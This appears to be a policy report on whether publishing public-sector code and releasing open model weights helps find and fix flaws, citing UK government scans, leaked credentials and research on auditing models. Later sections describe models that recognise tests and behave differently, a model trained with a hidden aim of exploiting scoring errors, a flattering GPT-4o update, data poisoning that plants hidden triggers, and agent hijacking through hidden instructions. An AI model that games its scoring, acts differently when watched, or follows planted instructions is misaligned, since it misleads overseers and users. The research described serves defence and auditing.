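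The Service concedes that publishing source code saves attackers time, since they can use the code to find where to look. AI may increase that advantage, especially where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. But AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack on services whose code is private. In both cases the owner has to fix the flaw before somebody exploits it, so the Service concludes that the ability to fix flaws quickly usually matters more than whether the code is public.

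Any public repository and the system it belongs to should therefore meet a minimum standard: a named owner, a monitored address for reports of flaws, automatic scanning, agreed deadlines for serious repairs, and no passwords or keys in the code. A team that cannot meet the standard should find the staff or retire the system. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* expressly rules out hiding the code instead.

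Departments may still close code that meets the standard if publishing it would create a specific and credible route to harm. They have to write down who the attacker is, what the code would add to that attacker's abilities, and how harm would realistically follow. The exception should be narrow and have an end date. The Service worries that a blanket closure would be hard to reverse, because code kept private gradually becomes less safe to publish. It also worries that other departments could easily copy a general appeal to "AI".

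The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but one step is an empirical claim with little evidence behind it. The Service attributes its view of what drives attacks to "user research". It does not report how much time source code saves an attacker who has a modern model, which is a crucial figure here. Academic research may not fill the gap soon. For the UK government's *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records from 2020 to 2026 and found 43 that met its criteria.

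### The argument for closing it

According to Kimmich and John, NHS England has not published a threat model. Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct its case, which is stronger than its critics acknowledge.

The Service itself concedes that source code helps attackers most where repairs are slow. An organisation with hundreds of repositories and a list of newly reported flaws might reasonably decide that it is in that position. Anderson found that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, but assumed that owners fix each flaw at once. When there is a backlog, openness speeds up attackers' search for flaws and helps the owner little.

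Cheap AI bug-finding also means that obscurity protects code less than it used to. Few experts, friendly or hostile, would spend a week reading the code of a minor appointment-booking tool. At about £32 a finding, an attacker can afford to scan all the code a health service has published. Friendly outsiders can do the same, but they usually have less reason than a criminal to spend the money.

An owner also doesn't need the public's help to use AI. Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a team in the Canadian province's technology ministry scanned 466 million lines of code in 20 hours. Anthropic sells the model the team used, so it is not a neutral source, but nothing technical prevents a government from scanning private code. An owner who searches thoroughly while the code stays private could find vulnerabilities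 before attackers do, which was much harder when testing depended on a few dozen employees.

There was also evidence of a real threat. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. On 30 November the government blamed AI-enabled attackers for an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. As KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) notes, the government has not shown how the attackers used AI, so it is not yet clear whether published source code played a part.

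This is a good case for closing selected repositories for a few months while their owners repair them, but a weaker one for closing most of them indefinitely. Copies of the old code survive, and attackers can exploit flaws they find there until NHS England fixes the running service. Closure does protect code written afterwards, which matters because new code tends to have the most bugs, but it also prevents outsiders from checking that code.

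Kimmich and John think the strongest objection is how quickly open-weight models catch up. They cite a July analysis by the AI Security Institute, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a somewhat longer gap. On either estimate, if a repository was closed in May because of one restricted model, an equivalent model would be available to download by the end of the year.

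That objection also supports the other side, because many more people will soon be able to scan whatever is public. The delay is valuable if the owner uses it to make repairs. By late November NHS England had withdrawn more code, and Näder saw no sign that it was returning to making code open by default.

### What the scans found

In the government's own trial, one team passed each repository through a chain of six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's conclusions, and a person then checked the result. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then used a model to work out whether an attacker could combine the weaknesses they found. The models could follow a flaw from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

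The teams found critical weaknesses that would have let attackers bypass log-ins, obtain data or run their own commands. The owners fixed all of them, and the UK government reports no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings. Some of the findings were already known and covered by other protections, so not every AI finding is a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

Openness helped the defenders because the published code had already passed checks for sensitive material. Departments could therefore send it to outside AI companies with little further review, whereas closed code would have needed more. The government planned to extend the trial to closed code.

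Since 2017, British public bodies have generally had to publish the code they write, so people outside government can search it for flaws. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the British security consultancy ControlPlane, used two commercial models, Claude Opus and Sonnet, to examine 349 codebases from 33 public bodies. He found leaked credentials or other vulnerabilities in about two-thirds of them. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026), which appears to describe the same research, puts the number of serious flaws at more than 100.

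In the worst case in Kobie's account, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working credential in a public repository for 18 months. The credential was for Entra ID, Microsoft's log-in service. ControlPlane wrote in its post on the case that a single request "confirmed that the credential was active". The credential gave access to every site in the Inspectorate's account on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents.

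ControlPlane sells security services, so alarming results help its business. It is also linked to the other side of the argument through its founder and chief executive, Andrew Martin, who was OpenUK's unpaid chief information security officer when he wrote Martin (2022), in *OpenUK Reports on the State of Open*. Neither interest makes the findings wrong, but both are reasons to check the two-thirds figure independently. The scan also didn't include private codebases for comparison, so it cannot show whether public code is worse.

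The case shows public scrutiny working in part. An outsider was able to inspect the code without anyone's permission and found serious problems. But the credential had been public for a year and a half, and the Inspectorate had not removed it. As with Heartbleed, publication let competent people inspect the code, but for a long time that was not enough to get the problem fixed.

A larger government exercise, Project Dromos, has since found more than 1,300 flaws in 18 departments, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) and *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (iTnews, 2026). The total alone doesn't show whether systems with public code were more vulnerable than the rest.

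### Flaws that publication reveals and leaks that it creates

The scans mix problems that publication affects in quite different ways.

| Problem | Would it exist if the code were private? | What closing the repository does | What removes the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a running service, such as a faulty log-in check | Yes | Slows attackers who have no copy | Correcting the code and updating the service |
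| A password or key left in the code | Yes, but far fewer people could see it | Hides it from anyone who has not already copied it | Cancelling the password or key |
| An automated process that strangers can set off through the repository | Only people with access could set it off | Shuts strangers out | Restricting what sets it off and what it may do |

The Service's claim that publication does not create weaknesses fits the faulty log-in check but fits a leaked password poorly, because publication exposes the password to strangers. To prevent this, the Service forbids passwords and keys in any repository, public or private. The rule is sensible, but people often break it. Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reports that researchers found more than half a million working credentials in public GitHub repositories. About 200,000 of them appeared after GitHub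 began trying to block such uploads by default.

Even security agencies can expose credentials in public repositories. A contractor for the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept dozens of the agency's credentials in a public repository named "Private CISA" for almost six months, according to Krebs on Security's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026). One file held the administrative keys to three government cloud servers, and another listed passwords in plain text. CISA quickly acknowledged a warning about the leak but took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many of the other credentials.

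The Ministry of Justice (2025) did better when some of its secrets became public in July 2025. Staff declared an incident at 16:59, identified the owner of one leaked access token by 17:20 and cancelled it at 18:04, after several attempts failed, partly because GitHub's instructions were wrong. An hour is a long time if automated attackers are watching, but it gives them much less opportunity than the Planning Inspectorate's 18 months.

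The government's scan also found a flaw in an old automated process in a key digital service's repository. The process ran whenever someone left a comment in a particular format on a proposed code change, and it copied text from the comment into a command. A stranger could therefore write a comment containing instructions that GitHub's machines would run, which could have exposed the project's access tokens and allowed the stranger to tamper with the code. GitHub's usual checks on unknown contributors didn't apply because they cover proposed changes, not comments.

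Closing that repository would have shut out strangers, and this is probably the clearest example in NHS England's favour. But the owner could also keep the code public and stop comments from starting the process, so that only trusted people could run it on the project's machines.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The UK government concluded from its trial that "finding isn't the same as fixing." The AI agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the department's normal repair process.

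The same problem exists on a much larger scale outside government. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent, though the true rate may be higher, since some reports are probably recent and a ledger can lag behind repairs.

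After maintainers write a fix, users still have to install it. PHP is an open-source programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Outside researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). The discovery and repair of the flaws matched how advocates of public scrutiny describe it.

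But word of the flaws leaked early, and website owners feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

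Cheap AI search therefore makes it easier for outsiders to find flaws, as the argument for public scrutiny requires, but puts much more strain on the people who fix them. The case for publishing code is still good when its owner can fix serious flaws within days. It is much weaker when nobody maintains the code, though hiding such code only postpones the problem while the service keeps running. A public body that closes its own repositories may still depend on PHP or other open components. Attackers can scan those as easily as before, so the body has to install fixes for them quickly whether or not it publishes its own code.

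## What outsiders can find in a released model

A released model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read line by line as they could NHS England's code. Models therefore need a separate test of the public-scrutiny argument's first two premises, that release gives outsiders what they need to find flaws and that competent people look for them.

### Why weights are not like source code

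The Heartbleed bug was in a specific place in the code, and a small correction removed it. A flaw in a model can't be located this way, because the weights have no names or comments and each one contributes to many unrelated answers. For example, no single weight causes a model to give worse medical advice in Polish than in English.

A released model also has a great many weights. A model with 7 billion is small by current standards, yet someone who read one weight per second would need about 220 years to finish and would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves. Hall and colleagues note that people often judge such systems by their inputs and outputs alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare this to evaluating a program without reading or changing its source code. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible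 inputs, so they have to guess which ones will be revealing.

The weights are still very useful to a tester, because a computer can work with them even though a person cannot read them. It can record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers calculated on the way to an answer. It can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input or to a weight would alter the output. A tester can use gradients to calculate which change to try next, while someone with only a chat window has to keep guessing which question might make the model fail.

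### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues call access through questions and answers alone "black-box" and full access to the weights "white-box". They use "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer made and tested the model, including the training data. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access but may include very little outside-the-box information.

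| Method | Questions and answers only | With the weights | With the weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Possible, but the provider can change the system at any time | Possible on a fixed copy, without the provider's filters | Testers can also check whether the model saw the test questions in training |
| Study of internal activity | Impossible, or limited to a few figures that the provider supplies | Possible | Researchers can also look for the data behind what they find |
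| Fine-tuning experiments | Only those the provider's service allows | Any kind | Researchers can also compare the new data with the original |
| Data audit | Impossible | Guesswork, based on the model's answers | Possible |
| Reproduction | Impossible | Others can repeat the tests but not the training | Possible in principle, with enough computing power |

Behavioural tests are the one method that works reasonably well on closed models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. It notes that auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, that the method works whatever is inside the system, and that the answers show how the system behaves in practice. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, needs to know how the whole product behaves, including its filters.

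Black-box testing is less useful for drawing lasting or general conclusions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test of recognising prime numbers, on which performance changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. A closed product may also combine a model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, and outsiders cannot tell which part produced an answer.

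Closed chat products also hide the probability the model assigned to its answer, which a doctor using the model for diagnosis would want to know. Asking the model how confident it is only produces more text, which may not match that probability. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is good enough for showing that something can happen, but not for studying internal mechanisms. Open weights are enough for behavioural tests and comparisons, but only sometimes for explaining a model's behaviour, which may require the training data or code.

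Researchers use the extra access that open weights give them. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 and identified 258 that needed a model's weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67 per cent of those papers and examined its internals in 27 per cent. In a comparison group of 137 papers on closed models, they did almost nothing except send prompts. But much of the fine-tuning was meant to improve a model at tasks such as mathematics or chemistry and had little to do with finding flaws. None of the open models in the study came with its original training data, so outsiders could not have audited that data.

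### Discoveries that needed weights or data

Miller and colleagues describe an experiment on models that accept pictures as well as text. The researchers used their access to the weights to craft images that controlled the model's output, and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Some images made the model produce a sentence of the researchers' choice or state a falsehood. Others got past its safeguards or extracted information from the text it was working with. This is a practical concern for any public body whose assistant reads pictures sent in by strangers. However, attackers who download the same weights can make the same calculations, so access to the weights helps both attackers and defenders, much as Anderson's theory predicts for source code.

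Access to internals also helps researchers find out whether models can tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every behavioural test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. The researchers recorded the models' activations on prompts typical of either tests or real use. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using only the activations.

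The signal grew with model size and followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplied the signal by roughly the same factor. The researchers suggest using this trend to forecast how well larger models will recognise tests. A successful probe does not prove that a model acts on the distinction, and the trend may not continue far beyond 70 billion weights. Outsiders could not have made this measurement if they had only been able to send the models prompts.

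The best-known discovery from open training data is that LAION-5B, a dataset released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, included links to child sexual abuse material. The dataset listed the web addresses and captions of 5.85 billion images, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He used safety scores supplied with the dataset to select suspicious entries, then used software to compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He also searched for images similar to the matches, and a Canadian child-protection centre helped verify the results.

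Thiel, an outsider who didn't need LAION's permission to examine the dataset, identified 3,226 suspected entries. LAION withdrew the dataset, worked with child-protection organisations to check its links against their lists, and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

It had taken 21 months, though, and other researchers had already warned in 2021 about disturbing material in a smaller LAION dataset. The correction did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on the old version. Still, outsiders could not run the same audit on the secret datasets used to train closed image generators, so it would be wrong to assume that those were cleaner.

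The closest thing to a controlled comparison of access levels is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit known errors in the automated scoring system used to train models like it. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Most open-weight releases also don't include the training data, so the result is better evidence for full openness than for open weights alone.

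### Who looks

Before release, only the developer is certain to have access to a model, and the tests it publishes give outsiders something to check. Open-weight developers publish little about their tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and proposes four evaluation standards suited to the particular risks of such models. One family met all four, and most met none. The standards measure specialised testing, so a family that failed them could still have gone through ordinary safety tests.

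Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Developers of six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone deliberately fine-tunes its model, gpt-oss, to be harmful. Developers may have done safety work they did not report, but outsiders cannot check it.

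*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined model cards, the information pages that accompany released models, for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. It found a card for 99.6 per cent of the models and safety-related content for 75.2 per cent. The second figure comes from a keyword search, so it could include cards that report no tests. Many cards offered only general warnings, such as that a model might produce harmful content. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

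Outside attention is plentiful but uneven. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 scientific papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 whose authors used language models in their research. The figures below are for the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Share of papers that used only one family | Share of papers that used several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba, China) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
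| Llama (Meta, US) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google, US) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral (France) | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Researchers who chose a single open-weight family chose Qwen about half the time. These figures measure use in research rather than inspection for flaws, so they show at most where flaws are likely to be found by accident. Mistral's small share should concern European public bodies that rely on its models, though they still appeared in more than 3,600 papers in six months, far more attention than most open-source software receives. The models most at risk of neglect are the many thousands of modified versions on Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues list evaluating models on that scale as an unsolved problem.

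Inspection also takes hardware. Most of the models in the papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights and could run on one or a few graphics processors. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and needs several of the largest data-centre chips even in a compact format. A university group can therefore examine small models thoroughly but may struggle with the most capable ones. Researchers continued a model's general training on large amounts of new text in only about 8 per cent of the papers, probably because few could afford it.

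Outsiders need specialised skills too. Almost anyone can report a strange answer, but designing a probe or a fair fine-tuning test requires training in machine learning, and finding a flaw in medical advice requires a clinician as well. Researchers may also face legal risks. Casper and colleagues (2026) write that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise not to act against good-faith testers, and that some create legal or technical obstacles to testing their safeguards.

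Automated tools are reducing the skilled work involved, at least for behavioural tests. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, while a third grades the conversations. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 starting scenarios. Petri only needs to exchange messages with a model, so it makes both open and closed models easier to test.

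Automating a deeper investigation was harder. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic gave an AI agent the task that its four human teams had attempted. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13 per cent of the time, and combining the results of many raised this to 42 per cent. Models have improved a lot since, so those rates are probably out of date. If agents can now do this work reliably, access to weights and data becomes more valuable, because many more people could use it. Someone would still have to check the agents' reports, as with government code.

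### Closed models and privileged auditors

Critics say that the comparison with open-source software does not hold for models. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations accepts that community review generally makes software more secure, but treats open-weight models as a different case, mainly because users can easily remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Both objections are serious, but they concern misuse and repair rather than finding flaws. The Centre largely agrees with the advocates about finding flaws, since it accepts that independent researchers can study and stress-test open models directly.

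Nobody can read weights, which is a better objection to the analogy with open-source software. But this is equally true of closed models, and outsiders can do even less with those. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that releasing the weights makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will identify harmful flaws, which is about right. Some flaws are particularly likely to be missed, such as planted behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

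The advocates' reply leaves out the closed developer's own staff, who have the weights, the data and the code. A rich company that studies its own model closely may well find more than outsiders find in an open model that few people study. But the public has to rely on the company's account of what it found. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that when outside evaluators tested OpenAI's models, the company had the final say over what appeared in its published safety reports. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers received at most black-box access, and Google did not name them.

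A third option is privileged access, in which a developer keeps the weights private but lets selected auditors work with them. Casper and colleagues described in 2024 how auditors could run whatever tests they liked through a special interface or in a secure room, under legal agreements, without being able to copy the weights. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends shared definitions of the access levels, so that developers, evaluators and governments mean the same thing by them.

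Companies have moved slowly in this direction. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, limited access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). But in January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reported that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described black-box access as typical for third-party evaluations. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box access is no longer enough, because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt their behaviour. Apollo would benefit from better access, but the probe experiments on open-weight models support its concern.

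Privileged auditors could in some ways learn more than the public can from an open-weight model, because a developer can show them training data and internal test results that it would never publish. But there would be few of them, the company would normally choose them and set their deadline, and other researchers could not repeat their work. Thiel, by contrast, did not need an invitation to audit LAION-5B.

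Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models give auditors full access before release, or release a model to progressively larger groups, so that someone can find serious flaws while the developer can still withhold the weights. None of the ten developers in the 2026 review by Casper and colleagues mentioned a staged release.

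## Repairing released models and trusting downloaded ones

A developer that has released a model's weights can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies people already have. This casts doubt on the third premise of the public-scrutiny argument, that someone repairs the flaws outsiders find and that the repairs reach the people who run the system. Anyone who downloads a model also has to decide whether to trust the file.

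### From report to repair

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software usually reports it privately to the maintainers, who correct the code, and a public catalogue lists the flaw under its own number. Administrators can then scan their machines for the affected version, and many programs update themselves. Updating is often slow, as the PHP flaws showed, but users can at least find out which versions are safe.

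The developer of a closed model can replace a faulty version without customers having to install anything, because customers reach the model through the developer's servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues recount that outside testers found the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

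OpenAI has no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could publish a better version or delete the original from its page, but existing copies would keep working.

Suppose a university finds that a popular open-weight model gives dangerous advice about drug doses in Polish. The developer trains the model further on correct examples, checks that this hasn't damaged anything else, and publishes new weights. A hospital that runs the original has to hear about the correction, download the new file and repeat its tests. A company that fine-tuned the original for pharmacies has a separate set of weights, which the new release does not change, so it has to repeat its fine-tuning. The pharmacies have to wait for the company, and may not know which model their product is based on.

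Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that corrections work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. They also warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all those applications. Several of them work for Z.AI, which releases prominent open-weight models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. They add that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A modified version may therefore have flaws that the original never had, which correcting the original would not remove.

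| Stage | Open-source program | Closed model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write a correction | The maintainers, or anyone with the skill | Only the developer | The developer, or anyone with the skill and hardware |
| What it involves | Usually a small change to the code | New training, a new filter or a return to an older version | New training, or a filter around the model |
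| How it reaches users | They install an update, often automatically | The developer changes the model for everyone | Each user downloads new weights and tests them |
| Modified versions | Their maintainers copy the correction across | The developer can update or withdraw them | Their makers repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights |

In one well-known attempt to repair another developer's model, the American company Perplexity tried to remove censorship from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. The model avoided subjects sensitive for the Chinese government or repeated the official line on them. A month after its release, Perplexity trained it further to answer such questions and published the result as R1 1776. As advocates of openness promise, Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission to do this.

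However, DeepSeek did not adopt the correction in its own releases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later described DeepSeek's update of the model, R1-0528, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may not have regarded the behaviour as a flaw, so this case is an imperfect test of the repair premise.

A better test would be a case in which outsiders reported an error, the developer released corrected weights, and somebody counted how many users switched, but no such case is well known. Switches would be hard to count because people run open-weight models in so many separate places that, as Casper and colleagues note, researchers struggle to track them. The repair premise is therefore unproven for model weights, although some repairs may have spread widely without anyone measuring it.

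Users can sometimes work around a flaw without waiting for new weights. The hospital could block questions about doses or add a filter that checks the model's answers. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who controls a model can easily switch such filters off. This is a serious problem for preventing misuse, but a much smaller one for a hospital that wants its filter to work.

### A copy that does not change

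GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update that OpenAI applied for everyone at once, and OpenAI could correct the model the same way. An organisation running a downloaded model that week would have seen no change in its behaviour.

Providers of closed models also change the systems around those models. When Anthropic relaunched its Fable 5 model in July 2026, a new filter began diverting requests that looked like hacking to an older model. According to Resilient Cyber (2026), a newsletter for security professionals, Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also catch more harmless programming work. Anthropic made the change for safety and notified users when it diverted a request, but users could not keep the previous setup.

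A downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. A public body can test one version, approve it, and rely on the results for as long as it keeps the same file and settings. It can also try a correction on a spare machine and reject it if the service gets worse. But it keeps every flaw it does not fix, so someone on its staff has to watch for corrections.

### Hidden triggers and poisoned data

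A hidden trigger is an input that sets off behaviour someone has planted in a model. For example, a model might summarise planning applications accurately for months, but recommend approval whenever a document contains a particular odd phrase. Ordinary tests would reveal this only if they happened to include the phrase.

The developer could plant such a trigger, and so could someone who modifies a released model and uploads the result. An outsider could also plant one by data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into the material a model learns from. Developers collect much of that material from public websites, which strangers can edit. Data poisoning affects closed models too, and the public has even less chance of noticing it there.

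Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project that involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful attack would make the model produce nonsense after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

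The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 indicated visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

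Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. The researchers made a version of Pythia switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. They chose Pythia, a fully open model, because its makers had published the code and intermediate versions needed to resume its training. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

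These results show that poisoning takes less material than researchers had thought, but they do not show that anyone has poisoned a model in public use. Anthropic limits the finding to simple triggers with low-stakes effects. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. They describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger.

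Triggers are hard to find because they can be very precise. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. If a trigger could be any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years.

Testers who have a model's weights can do better than guessing. Some scanning methods work backwards from the model's internal calculations to inputs that might produce suspicious behaviour. An investigator who also has the training data could search it for a phrase that repeatedly appears just before strange text. But Souly and colleagues cite work in which attackers taught a model to respond to a particular prompt without ever including that prompt in the data. Finding a trigger is strong evidence of tampering, but a scan may miss triggers of a kind it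 wasn't designed to detect. Current methods therefore cannot certify that a model has no hidden triggers, whichever country it comes from.

### What US evaluators measured

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so European public bodies must decide whether to trust them. The developers' own safety results are little help because few are published. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The count doesn't cover Western developers, so it isn't evidence that Chinese developers disclose less.

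CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, has published the most detailed independent results. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights rather than through the developer's online service. The results therefore apply to anyone who downloads the same files.

One of its main tests concerns the hijacking of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sorting email. CAISI explains that the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them and, for example, send the attacker private data. This is a serious risk for a public body whose assistant reads letters from strangers.

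NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details. R1-0528 also answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

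By the following summer, at least one Chinese developer had done much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks tested worked on that model. When an automated system designed attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. The second test covered only one task, but the results suggest that DeepSeek's weakness is not common to all Chinese or all open-weight models.

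CAISI tested the closed American models with their providers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any added filters, because an organisation hosting GLM-5.2 would start without them. This is a fair comparison of what each customer receives, but less so of the models themselves, since a careful host can add its own filters.

CAISI also measured political bias, and NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Answers from the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because results can vary this much by language, a ministry that works in Czech or Greek should run its own tests.

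The evaluations leave considerable gaps. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only ability and cost. Results can also arrive late. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then stayed inside the government for months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published much faster, four days before the deadline Moonshot AI had set for releasing the model's weights. It measured hacking ability and safeguards but did not look for hidden flaws.

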